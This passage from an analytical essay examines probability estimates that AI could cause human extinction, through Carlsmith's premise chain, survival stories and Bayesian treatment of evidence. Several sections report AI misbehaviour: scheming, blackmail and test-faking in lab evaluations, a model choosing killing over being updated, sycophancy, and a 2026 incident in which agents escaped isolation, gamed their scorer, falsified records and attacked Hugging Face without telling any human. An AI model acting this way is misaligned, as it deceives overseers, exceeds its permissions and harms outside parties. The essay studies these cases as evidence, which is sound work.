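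Breaking the claim into steps also helps to locate disagreements. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay written for a prize competition, reports a survey that put a similar chain of steps to 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom called themselves experts. It asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most kinds of task. The experts and the full sample nearly agreed that there would be strong incentives to build AGI. They differed most over whether an AI with the means to do great damage would disempower roughly all of humanity, which the experts put at 76% on average and the full sample at 57%. The essay attributes almost all of the gap between the experts' overall estimate of 29.6% and the full sample's 18.7% to this step. The estimates for each step make it possible to check this, and it is an overstatement, because putting the experts'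 76% into the full sample's chain raises its overall estimate only to 24.9%, a little over half of the way.

The product of the premises' probabilities is much less precise than it looks. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for his premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he reported that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares agreed that the risk was at least 5% but thought that figure much too low.

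### Why the product can be too high or too low

Leaving out a step makes the result too high. If someone goes directly from harmful power-seeking to existential catastrophe, they skip Carlsmith's fifth premise, and the remaining five give 12.8% instead of 5.1%. Omissions are hardest to see in a claim with only one step. When someone says there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone, readers can't tell whether that person considered how many things would have to happen first.

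Understating the probability of each step out of caution makes the combined estimate too low. Suppose that six things must happen, and each has a 95% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all six is then 74%. A forecaster who thinks 95% sounds overconfident and writes 80% for each step will get 26%. If she splits each step in two and writes 80% twelve times, she will get 7%, though she has learned nothing new about the event.

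Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. The AI Alignment Forum's entry on the *multiple stage fallacy* illustrates it with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination and gave him at best a 50% chance at each, which comes to about 2% overall. By late March Trump had passed four stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance that Trump would pass the other two, but prediction markets, where people bet on such outcomes, put it at 75%. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Yudkowsky suggests that Silver had failed to imagine how he would see Trump after those victories. Such a failure is the same mistake as treating the two floodgates as unrelated.

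The entry acknowledges that Trump's success does not prove that 2% was unreasonable in 2015, since unlikely things sometimes happen. The stronger criticism is of the 50% assigned to each of the last two stages. Yudkowsky goes too far in concluding that nobody should use the method at all. The multiplication rule is a theorem, so a bad result must come from bad inputs or from treating optional steps as necessary. Carlsmith points out that the alternative, forecasting the conclusion directly, can hide how many things have to happen.

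Carlsmith tested for this bias by compressing his argument into three premises. He again got about 5%, but admitted this was a weak check because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six. The survey is a little more informative because respondents also estimated the final probability directly. In the full sample, the average direct estimate was 23.2%, while multiplying the average answers for each step gave 18.7%. For the experts, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. Multiplying therefore lowered the result by about a fifth to a quarter. This bias is noticeable but far too small to turn a near certainty into 5%, and the figures come from a few dozen volunteers who were already interested in the subject.

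Ignoring other routes to the same outcome also makes the result too low. Carlsmith calls his product a lower bound for this reason. For example, people might deploy a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, with no strong incentive to build it. If a second, independent route had a 5% chance, the total risk would be nearly 10%.

But listing many routes to an outcome can inflate an estimate, just as listing many stages can shrink one. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* describes this error, which arises because people find middling probabilities reasonable. Someone who thinks of ten independent routes and gives each of them 5%, because a smaller number feels dismissive, will arrive at a total of about 40%. If the right figure for each were 0.1%, the total would be about 1%. The routes may also not be independent. For example,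 ten ways for an AI system to seize power all require somebody to build a system capable of it.

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* raises a further difficulty, that people are very unsure of the numbers they multiply. Its author drew one survey answer at random for each step, multiplied them, and repeated this 5,000 times. Just over half of the results were below 3%, because a single very low answer makes the whole product low and no high answer can make up for it. The essay's headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of the results, a kind of average that gives great weight to small values. It is the wrong average for deciding whether a precaution is worth taking. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 20% or 0.2% should put the probability of catastrophe at the ordinary average, 10.1%, rather than the geometric mean, 2%. The essay notes that the ordinary average of its own results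 is much higher than 1.6%.

### What would have to go right

The question can also be approached by asking how humanity might survive. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, begins with a two-premise argument: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Anyone who expects humanity to survive has to reject one of these premises, and the paper describes four ways of doing so.

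- **Technical plateau:** the science proves too hard, and nobody manages to build extremely powerful systems.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research.
- **Alignment:** the systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying us.
- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying us.

Each story has its own weakness. The money and talent going into AI make a technical plateau less likely, and a ban would have to hold even though every country could gain by breaking it. Powerful systems might compete with people for resources, which is a reason to doubt that they will be aligned. Oversight depends on things that can fail, such as a human supervisor or an off switch. Cappelen and colleagues say their approach puts the burden of proof on sceptics. Rearranging an argument can't settle who has to provide evidence, but it does prevent sceptics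 from attacking other people's premises without saying why things will turn out well.

Destruction requires all four stories to fail. If each has a 50% chance of coming true once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 6.25%. At 90% each it is 1 in 10,000, and at 10% each it is 66%. A ninefold difference in the chance given to each story therefore changes the chance of destruction by a factor of 6,561. Cappelen and colleagues consider the 90% figures too optimistic and conclude that the risk is at least 5%. They point out that even someone who gives the two plateaus a combined chance of 80% must believe that, if both fail, alignment or oversight has at least a 75% chance of succeeding to keep the risk at or below 5%.

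This estimate is still a product of tentative probabilities, and it has the same weakness as Carlsmith's. Adding a fifth survival story at 50% would halve the moderate estimate from about 6% to about 3%. The result also depends on assuming that any one success is enough. If survival instead required four things to go right, each with a 50% chance, the probability of destruction would be 94%. Someone who thinks oversight must succeed in every country and for every new generation of systems holds a view closer to this second model. Two people can therefore agree on every individual probability and still reach very different estimates of the risk.

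The stories can also interfere with one another. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a city. This success of oversight removes the best chance of a ban on further research, because nobody is alarmed enough to impose one. In 2040 a stronger system evades the same technology and destroys humanity.

Their figures are not directly comparable with Carlsmith's because they cover a few thousand years and use a definition of destruction that includes a drastic, lasting fall in population and a loss of human autonomy. A steady risk of 0.1% a year adds up to about 5% over 50 years but 63% over 1,000, so a person could accept both a high risk over their longer period and a low risk by 2070.

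### Assumptions that go unstated

A chain can only include steps that somebody has noticed. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for unnoticed steps in 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk, which they found through two academic databases in September 2024.

Many of the reviewed papers start by discussing AI and end by discussing AGI, without explaining how one would develop into the other. Some assume that consciousness will emerge from greater computing power. Others infer general ability from success at games or tests that compare machines with people. Many assume that capabilities will keep growing or will suddenly leap ahead. One exception is a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues that growth would run into limits on resources and hardware. Almost none discuss what AI development depends on, including chips, data centres, investment and politics.

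An unstated assumption may still be true, and some of these matter little to the stronger arguments. Carlsmith's premises require planning and an understanding of power but not consciousness, and Sienicki and Sienicki explicitly say that catastrophe doesn't require consciousness. Carlsmith also considers how a shortage of money, computers or factories might hold a system back. The assumption about growth matters more because it directly affects his first premise. But a critic who adds "there will be enough chips" as a seventh step would count the same doubt twice if the 65% for the first premise already allows for a shortage.

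Bareis and colleagues conclude that these futures are speculative "wishful worries" rather than plausible developments that policymakers should prioritise. Their evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that many papers left out steps they needed to defend. They acknowledge that their databases don't cover everything, and much of the debate takes place in books, blogs and reports. Their list of questions for readers is still useful. The questions include whether a writer expects growth to be steady or exponential, and whether the writer has a financial or political interest in drawing attention to AI. Optimists should face the same questions, since a confident forecast of survival may rest on an undefended assumption that the technology will plateau.

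### From great harm to extinction

Great harm can fall far short of extinction, as with the engineered virus in the first section. Carlsmith's fourth premise requires $1 trillion of damage, which he equates to about six Hurricane Katrinas. He cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States alone $16 trillion, so an AI disaster could satisfy the premise and still cost far less than a pandemic that civilisation survived. He calls the difference between that much damage and the disempowerment of humanity very big, and puts the probability of going from one to the other at 40%.

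There are reasons to choose a figure lower than Carlsmith's 40%. A damaging failure would probably lead to product recalls, new laws and perhaps bans, much as nuclear accidents led some countries to cut back on nuclear power. A system seeking power would also need computers, money and perhaps human workers, which people could try to withhold. But Carlsmith observes that nuclear contamination does not try to spread or avoid being cleaned up, whereas a power-seeking system would work against the people containing it. It might also behave well until resistance was likely to succeed, and if capabilities rose quickly, governments would have little time to learn from earlier failures. His 40% is a guess about whether such a system would overcome people's efforts to stop it.

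Carlsmith's original 5% is an estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe, which people could survive, so it is a mistake to quote it as the probability of human extinction. His sixth premise is only that humanity's loss of power would be such a catastrophe. To get from his argument to Hubinger's claim that AI could kill all humans, one would have to replace the probability of that premise with the probability that everyone dies once humanity has lost power. Carlsmith gives no figure for that. The probabilities of his first five premises multiply to 5.4%, so a 50% chance that everyone then dies would make the probability of extinction 2.7%, and a 10% chance would make it about 0.5%.

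Sienicki and Sienicki list the steps a fuller argument would need when extinction follows a disaster. The hazard must have serious effects in the real world, those effects must spread widely, and attempts to intervene must fail. The result must be a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, and survival or recovery must then fail. They say that each transition needs its own evidence, and that blocking one makes only that pathway safer. An argument about a gradual loss of power needs different steps, in which people hand over decisions, lose real influence, and finally lose any realistic way of regaining it.

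Researchers can study whether isolated groups could feed themselves after a collapse, whatever caused it, and the answer would be relevant to nuclear war and asteroid impacts as well as AI. Survivors of an asteroid impact would face only its after-effects, but hostile AI systems might still be operating and trying to kill the people who remained. Evidence that survivors could feed themselves would be much less reassuring in that case.

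## What present incidents show, and what the claim should predict

Some steps in a chain like Carlsmith's concern behaviour that people can already look for. AI systems have cheated on tests, resorted to blackmail in simulations and, in July 2026, broken into another company's servers. How strongly such incidents support the claim that AI could kill everyone depends on how likely they would have been if the claim were false, and on what its proponents expected to see beforehand.

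### What one example can establish

One example can prove that something is possible. Anyone who believed in June 2026 that separately running AI agents would never join forces against an outside company had to give up that belief in July. But one example doesn't show how often something happens, because for that we also need to know how many times it could have happened and didn't. It also doesn't show how large the thing can grow. A kitchen fire proves that a house can burn, but to judge whether a city can burn, we need to know how close together the houses stand, how dry the weather is and how soon the fire brigade arrives.

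An example can still change a probability. Suppose a woman gives a claim a prior of 5% and hears of an incident twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Her odds go from 5 to 95 to 10 to 95, or about 9.5%. If she then hears of five more incidents, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, and doubles the odds for each, they reach 320 to 95, or about 77%.

That calculation is right only if the incidents are independent. Whether we assume the claim is true or false, one incident must not change the probability of the next. Six photographs of the same muddy patch below a dam are no stronger evidence than one, so they would leave her at 9.5%. Incidents that share some of their causes fall in between. If the first has a ratio of 2, and each later one has a ratio of only 1.1 given those before it, the combined ratio is about 3.2 and she ends at 14.5%.

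How people collect examples also affects how much the examples show. Millions of people use AI models every day, so someone looking for six alarming cases will find them whether the models misbehave once in a thousand conversations or once in a million. Finding six cases therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1. To learn more, the collector would have to say in advance how many cases to expect under each view.

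### Six examples of "alien drives"

Yudkowsky and Soares give their own list in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, a page on their book's website. They think that training leaves an AI system with strange drives that coincide with helpfulness in ordinary conditions and come apart from it in unusual ones. Since a truly helpful system and a strange one would both behave well most of the time, they look at the exceptions:

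- An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 schemed, resorted to blackmail and tried to write self-spreading malware during tests.
- Nine out of ten models chose, or at least acted out choosing, to kill a person rather than undergo an update, in a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic wrote.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on hard programming tasks by faking the tests.
- Grok, a model from the company xAI, produced antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler".
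- ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
- Chatbots encouraged delusions in some users, and a few of those cases involved psychosis or suicide.

Some of these six observations are related. The first two come from scenarios that testers designed to provoke bad behaviour, and the last two overlap, since a model that flatters its users will also tend to agree with their delusions. Treating each pair as a single example leaves four, which would raise a 5% prior to about 46% instead of 77%. Even 46% is too high, because the companies train their models in similar ways. Yudkowsky and Soares add that Claude appears so often because Anthropic is the only company that sets up the relevant laboratory tests. The number of examples therefore depends partly on which companies run such tests.

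The best-known reply is *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of the AI company Mechanize. They object to the book's fictional passages and its analogy with evolution, but their main complaint is that the book lacks evidence. They argue that all six behaviours are distinctly human, since people blackmail, cheat and flatter, and Hitler was human. The behaviours are also rare, they say, since most chatbots are no more antisemitic than most people. They conclude that the list supports a theory of "human drives" better than one of alien drives.

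Much of this disagreement is about which rival view to compare the theory with. Yudkowsky and Soares compare theirs with the view that it is easy to make AI systems nice. Suppose, with invented figures, that an episode like Grok's had a 60% chance if training produces alien drives, a 60% chance if it produces human-like ones, and a 10% chance if niceness is easy. Someone who began by thinking the three views equally likely would then give them probabilities of 46%, 46% and 8%. The episode would be good evidence against the view that niceness is easy, but it would not help decide between the other two.

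Other observations are better evidence than blackmail that AI drives are alien rather than human. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* mentions long conversations between models that descend into gibberish, and a model that kept walling Minecraft players into a small box to protect them. In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a point-by-point reply to the Mechanize essay, S.K. adds the persona obsessed with spirals that one version of ChatGPT developed, which few people would call a normal human failing. These cases are mostly harmless, so they support the theory's claim that AI drives are strange but do not change the evidence for its claim that they are dangerous.

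Human drives would not be very reassuring either. S.K. points out that ordinary human drives did not keep Germans from supporting the Nazis. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay calls the question of alienness a red herring, because a single human who became superintelligent would also be dangerous. That seems right about danger, but resemblance to people matters more for prediction, since we have long experience of human failings and know how to watch for them. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith grants that the worry about alien drives has real force but finds it less alarming than Yudkowsky does.

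Both sides can also cite the same evidence about rarity. According to Anthropic's report on the final version of Claude Opus 4, extreme actions were rare and hard to provoke, but more common than in earlier models. A low rate is somewhat reassuring if each failure does limited harm, but much less so if one failure could be irreversible or if the rate rises as models improve.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

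In July 2026 OpenAI ran a test of hacking ability on tens of thousands of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. OpenAI later gave the records to three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, organisations that study dangerous behaviour in AI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents set up a shared message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. In less than a week they sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face.

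For a forecaster, this incident is closer to a single observation of how one model behaves under certain conditions than to 700 separate observations. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of the same unreleased research model, and they read the same messages and urged one another on. Under those conditions, the behaviour was common. Only a small minority of the agents that OpenAI launched ever used the message board, but over 90% of the 533 that were active on it during the main phase of the attack quickly joined in. The rate of misbehaviour in ordinary conversations would have been a poor guide to what these agents did.

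The agents' instructions only partly explain their attack on Hugging Face. Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* reports that OpenAI had prompted the model to "pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths", which helps to explain why the agents turned to hacking. But the instructions also restricted them to the specified weakness. Many of the agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside the task, and one called it malicious and did not take part. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks.

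In the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Khlaaf says that OpenAI neglected basic engineering practices that would have prevented the incident, and that talk of autonomy or intent in the models lets the company escape responsibility. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) provides evidence of carelessness. It reports that a monitoring tool had alerted the company to suspicious activity on 27 June, and that on-call staff decided not to stop the evaluation.

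Weak safeguards explain how the agents were able to attack Hugging Face, but not why they tried, so Khlaaf's explanation is compatible with any account of the agents' aims. In Carlsmith's chain, the step from serious damage to permanent loss of power depends on how well people contain a system that misbehaves. A leading company received a warning and carried on, which is a reason to raise the probability of that step a little, though people know how to correct careless engineering.

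A simpler account of the agents' aims is that they were trying very hard to pass a test. An estimated 30 to 40% of the tasks could not be completed in the permitted way, and the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually received one of these. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the program that would score their work, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 in broader access to infrastructure or credentials. These counts are rough because the investigators did not check them carefully, and the classifier, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident.

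Eagerness to pass does not explain everything. Twenty-one of the 100 gave helping other agents as a reason, and some agents ruined their own chance of passing to get information for the others. One researcher suggested that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in some situations, which could explain this, but the investigation did not cover the question.

The records give less support to the idea that the agents had a hidden plan against humanity. The agents worked hard to mislead the automated scorer, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsified entries, but the investigators found only rare, weak signs that the agents intended to deceive people. When one agent proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to data, another objected that this would be manipulative, and the first dropped the idea. But no agent reported the attack to a human and only a handful considered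 doing so, which is hard to reconcile with the view that making AI systems nice is easy.

So the incident favours a learned determination to get a passing score, combined with a readiness to go along with other agents, over simple obedience or a plot. It also supports Carlsmith's starting idea that access and resources are useful for almost any goal, since agents with no interest in Hugging Face for its own sake tried to seize control of its systems. It is much less relevant to his later steps. Someone who became certain of his first three premises because of the incident, but kept his figures for the rest, would still put the risk of existential catastrophe at only about 25%. The incident doesn't show whether agents could hold on to power against people who knew about them and were trying to remove them. An outside process apparently shut down many of the agents, and Hugging Face then locked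 out the rest.

Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, draws a more alarming conclusion. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she says that compared with the cheating of six months earlier, the incident feels more than halfway to a full takeover by AI. She had expected a few agents that had escaped separately and were looking for answers to copy, so the scale, the cooperation and the tampering with records all surprised her. Her surprise is informative because she follows the subject closely. But "halfway" is her estimate of progress towards something that has never happened, and she infers the speed of that progress by comparing two points in time. Each of the later stages she describes also needs its own evidence: agents hiding inside the company, corrupting its monitoring, bringing newer models over to their side and finally controlling systems on which governments depend.

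The most useful facts are still missing. Under the agreement with OpenAI, the investigators did not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigations of such incidents to answer these questions and to assess whether the developer's remedies would address the causes. If a particular kind of training had rewarded agents for passing by any means, that would suggest an ordinary, correctable fault.

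### Could anything count against the claim?

In the CNN report that Scripps News carried, Khlaaf said she wanted a claim that could be disproved because scientific claims need this property, called falsifiability, to keep them from becoming like religious arguments. Barnett and colleagues compare Yudkowsky and Soares's method to theology for the same reason. A claim that everyone will be dead by September 2036 is literally falsifiable, because it will be proved wrong if anyone is alive then. The critics mean that nothing we could observe before that date would count against it.

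Barnett and colleagues ask that the prediction follow from a theory that has passed tests on earlier systems. They say it would be unreasonable to demand proof from a superintelligence that already exists. Engineers meet this standard when they calculate that a bridge will collapse under a load it has never carried, because their theory has already predicted how beams behave under smaller loads. According to Barnett and colleagues, Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models or predict that such capable systems would be easy to make friendly, and then said that their theory had always been compatible with friendly models.

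Yudkowsky and Soares discount friendly behaviour because a company trains a model repeatedly until it says that it is friendly, so the model's statement is little evidence of what drives it. Barnett and colleagues respond with the analogy of a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office. The cookies might be part of a plot to poison everyone, but that is implausible without specific evidence of a plot.

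The cookie example helps their argument less than it seems to. A poisoner and a generous colleague would both bring cookies, so the cookies have a likelihood ratio of about 1. We dismiss the plot because we know that very few office workers are poisoners, and nobody has a similar base rate for advanced AI systems. Their stronger argument concerns what models do in new situations, where training has not dictated the answer. They say that people give models new tools and tasks every day and rarely, if ever, catch them plotting to kill everyone. S.K. replies that no present model could survive without people or take over, so even a hostile one would gain nothing by trying. If so, both sides should expect to see no plots, and the absence of plots supports neither side.

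That reply has a consequence, because if an observation would raise the probability of a claim, its absence must lower it. Suppose that alarming incidents had an 80% chance of appearing by now if the claim is true and a 40% chance if it is false. Someone with a prior of 5% who sees them rises to 9.5%. Had none appeared, the likelihood ratio would have been 20% divided by 60%, or one third, and the same person should have fallen to 1.7%. The drop would be tiny if the incidents had been improbable either way, say 2% against 1%. But Yudkowsky and Soares say that the six examples are just what their theory predicts, so they cannot also say that a clean record would have been no evidence against it. On the same page, they warn against assuming that lessons from current models will carry over to superintelligence. That warning weakens the evidence from bad behaviour as much as the evidence from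 good behaviour.

Defenders of the claim have three general replies to the charge that it is unfalsifiable. One is that both sides may expect the same observations until late in AI's development. Two people can agree that AI systems will grow more capable and act more independently, and disagree only about the outcome. Optimism is then just as hard to test as pessimism. The logic is correct, but it implies that the shared observations give nobody a reason to change their prior beliefs, so this reply can't justify being nearly certain of catastrophe any more than being nearly certain of safety.

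The two sides disagree about some of what happens before the end. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a gap between the time when an AI system is too weak to kill us and the time when it would succeed, so methods tested before the gap must work on the first try after it. Barnett and colleagues see a continuum. They place Microsoft partway along it, because nobody could easily switch the company off but it could not take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle stage, in which people will notice problems and fix them. The Hugging Face incident looks like an early example of that stage. Fixes that work on the next, more capable models would be evidence for Barnett and colleagues' view, while repeated failures would support Yudkowsky and Soares.

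Another reply is that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it. A physicist cannot say when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it survives for an hour is about one in a billion billion. A good chess program will beat a beginner with moves the beginner cannot foresee. These predictions are sound because we have tested the law of decay on many atoms and the program in many games, but nobody has watched a superintelligence win or lose against humanity. Someone who can predict an endpoint can usually predict something about the path too. The physicist also predicts that half of a large sample will have decayed after one minute, and an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where to point a telescope next week. A person who is confident about extinction but can say nothing about the years before it has to explain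 why this case is different.

The last reply is that an untestable claim is not necessarily false. This is correct, because if we can't test a claim, we can't test its denial either, and the two can't both be false. Some readers of the Mechanize essay add that a logical argument can show that a danger will arise even though no present system displays it. That is true if the premises are secure, but many of the premises in this dispute are about what training does to AI systems, which experiments can address. If a claim can't be tested, neither side is justified in being very confident about it.

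### A model too complex to study

Theory could perhaps provide evidence that experiments can't. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) note that it would be dangerous to build a powerful AI system to find out whether it would kill everyone. They therefore ask what a mathematical model or simulated world would have to contain before it could help to settle the question. They take no position on whether the danger is real.

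They illustrate their method with a rocket. Alice is sure that her rocket will land on the Moon. Bob objects that it is pointing straight at the Moon, which will have moved by the time the rocket arrives. A model used to test Bob's objection can be inaccurate in many ways, but it must include the Moon's motion, so a diagram with a stationary Moon is useless however precise it is.

Kovarik and colleagues apply the same method to a hypothesis they call the weak version of Extinction-level Goodhart's Law. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The extinction-level version is the claim that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, will result in human extinction. The argument is that our attempts to specify what we value will be imperfect, and that an AI system with an imperfect goal will have reason to take the world apart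 for resources. Enough of this would kill us, since we depend on our surroundings, and a powerful enough system would get round any restriction we placed on it.

The model must reflect each step of the argument. Happiness and harm must be hard to define within it, so a game with one button for "help" and another for "harm" would be too simple. It must be possible to dismantle almost everything in the model, and some outcome must represent human extinction. The system must have at least one way round its restrictions, perhaps through other agents, copies of itself, or a route its designers did not foresee. The model's builders must also have tried to make it resemble the real situation, because a model rigged to give a certain result provides no evidence.

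Each demand seems to make the model more complicated, but to reach a rigorous conclusion, experts must find a strategy for the system and prove that it is close to the best. They can do this for simple decision problems and some forms of poker, but those contain nothing like extinction. The real world meets every demand but is too complicated for anyone to solve this way. Current scientific methods might therefore be unable to show whether AI poses a risk of extinction.

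Kovarik and colleagues present this as a possibility, not a proven result. Somebody might yet find a model that is both rich enough and simple enough. Their hypothesis also covers only systems that pursue a goal with unlimited power, so even proving it would not show that any real system will become that dangerous. They see hope in dividing the question into smaller ones and studying each with a manageable model. Incidents can help with that. For example, the agents in OpenAI's test got round their isolation by cooperating, which is a real case of one step in the argument, at a level of ability that people survived and could study. For now, the lack of a formal model supports neither side, because we would expect it whichever side is right.

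### When absence is evidence

Some sceptics argue from what has not happened. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) goes back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a sufficiently intelligent machine could set off an "intelligence explosion", with each machine designing a better one. Sixty years later, El Louadi writes, nobody has observed sustained self-improvement, independent strategic awareness or a deadly misalignment that resists correction. Defenders of the warning often say that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, but El Louadi replies that after so long the absence should make us more sceptical.

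The absence of a warning sign can be evidence. In the first section's example, muddy water appeared below 60% of eroding dams and 5% of sound ones. Clear water therefore appears below 40% of eroding dams and 95% of sound ones, a likelihood ratio of about 0.42, so finding it lowers the probability of erosion from 2% to about 0.9%. But the absence of muddy water is not evidence either way if the reservoir was empty that day, since no water could have seeped out, or if nobody went to look.

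Most of El Louadi's sixty years hardly count as evidence, because no computer of 1975 or 1995 could have redesigned itself or plotted against anyone, even if Good was completely right. Only the years with capable systems count, and there have been few of them.

El Louadi does draw one prediction from Good's idea, that each improvement should require less human effort as machines take over the work. He reports the opposite. Between 2021 and 2025, the yearly gain on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for AI models, fell from 16.1 to 3.6 points while spending on research rose steeply. This is the right kind of test, but MMLU is a poor measure for it. Scores cannot exceed 100%, so gains must shrink as models approach the top, however fast they are improving in other ways.

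His record also ends in November 2025. Less than eight months later, agents were dividing up work, sending one another assignments and planning around what they thought a scorer would check. This may not amount to the strategic awareness he had in mind, but it comes closer than anything he described. Anyone who lowered their estimate because such behaviour was absent should now raise it.

Somebody also has to be able to notice and report the sign. Wijk and colleagues note that, by OpenAI's own account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May 2026. This behaviour did not appear in the public record for two months. The LessWrong post *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public* argues that outsiders know about OpenAI's internal failures only because the agents happened to attack another company.

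Secrecy of this kind greatly weakens the argument from silence. The incidents in the earlier example have an 80% chance of occurring if the claim is true and a 40% chance if it is false. If the public hears about such incidents only one time in ten, the chance of a public report is 8% or 4%, and silence has a likelihood ratio of 92 divided by 96. Someone who gives the claim a 5% probability should then lower it only to 4.8%, compared with 1.7% under full disclosure. Companies that want the public to be reassured by the absence of incidents therefore have a reason to let outsiders look for them.

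### What a usable prediction looks like

A prediction made before the event can settle more than an argument about past incidents, because nobody can adjust it afterwards. To be useful, it needs a date well before the catastrophe, an outcome that outsiders can check, and substantially different probabilities from the two sides. Suppose a pessimist gives some event a 60% chance within a year and an optimist gives it 10%. An onlooker who had thought them equally credible should move to about 86% in the pessimist's favour if it happens, and to about 69% in the optimist's favour if it doesn't. By comparison, ten years of survival would move the onlooker in the first section only to 53%.

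The dispute over the Mechanize essay suggests a prediction of this kind. Barnett and colleagues say that developers made language models far more controllable by releasing them, observing problems and correcting them in the next version. Yudkowsky, in a remark that S.K. quotes, thinks companies may well control the delusions that chatbots encourage, but by patches that push the weirdness further from view. Testers could put successive models into situations that the developers had not seen when they made their corrections. Misbehaviour should become rarer in familiar situations whoever is right. In the new situations, it should also become rarer if Barnett and colleagues are right, but persist if Yudkowsky is.

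A model that recognises the test may behave well until it is over, so a high rate of misbehaviour would be more informative than a low one. Testers could reduce this problem by using records from ordinary work, or by first measuring how often the models can tell a test from ordinary work. A result in the pessimists' favour would support only one step of their argument, that corrections don't carry over to new situations. It would not show that a system could defeat everyone who tried to stop it.

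At the end of August 2026, Cotra wrote that the most advanced agents would probably be capable, within six months, of keeping a hidden and lasting operation running inside an AI company. The forecast is bold and its deadline is near, but a company that found no such operation in March 2027 could not tell whether the agents were unable to run one, had not tried, or had hidden it successfully. A controlled exercise would give clearer evidence. One team would instruct agents to set up such an operation on an isolated copy of the company's systems, and another team would try to find it with the company's usual tools. Cotra and a sceptic would each have to write down beforehand how long the operation must last to count as a success, and how far they would change their estimates if it failed.

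## What hypothetical scenarios can show

A controlled exercise can test whether agents could hide inside a company, but nobody can stage the later steps of the claim, in which AI systems defeat governments and people die everywhere, so the public mostly gets stories about them. CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) reports that Coxon admitted after resigning that "it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios" and said he needed to work on it. It also quotes Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a cybersecurity researcher on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, who calls the doomsday arguments "sci-fi". Business Today's *Could AI really kill us all?* describes a similar split among contributors to MIT Technology Review, one of whom sees no realistic way for AI with present-day capabilities to kill everyone.

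A scenario can be good for one purpose and useless for another, so it helps to ask what its author wants it to do.

### Four uses of a scenario

A story can show that an outcome is possible. Suppose a town's officials believe that only a damaged dam could flood them. An engineer describes a landslide that falls into the reservoir and pushes a wave over an intact dam, as happened at Vajont in Italy in 1963, when about 2,000 people died. The officials are wrong if the slope above their own reservoir can collapse, but somebody has to drill into the hillside to find out whether it can. Similarly, a scenario in which AI wipes out humanity proves that this is possible only if there are independent grounds for thinking that every step is possible. Merely finding no contradiction in the scenario establishes much less.

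Scenarios can also explain how something would work, even if they aren't realistic. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, people tell an advanced AI to make as many paper clips as it can, and it turns the whole Earth into paper clip factories. Hardly anyone expects that to happen, but the example explains why a machine could destroy people without hating them, if they were in the way of its goal. Researchers would need experiments to find out whether real systems would pursue a goal so single-mindedly.

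Planners use scenarios to find weak points. Imagining a burst dam may reveal that the only road out of town runs along the river, which the town should know even if the dam is unlikely to burst. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* offers policymakers five scenarios, ranging from a new slump in AI to an intelligence explosion, and suggests testing policies against all of them. Planners don't need to believe a particular scenario to use it this way, but they may neglect dangers that no scenario covers.

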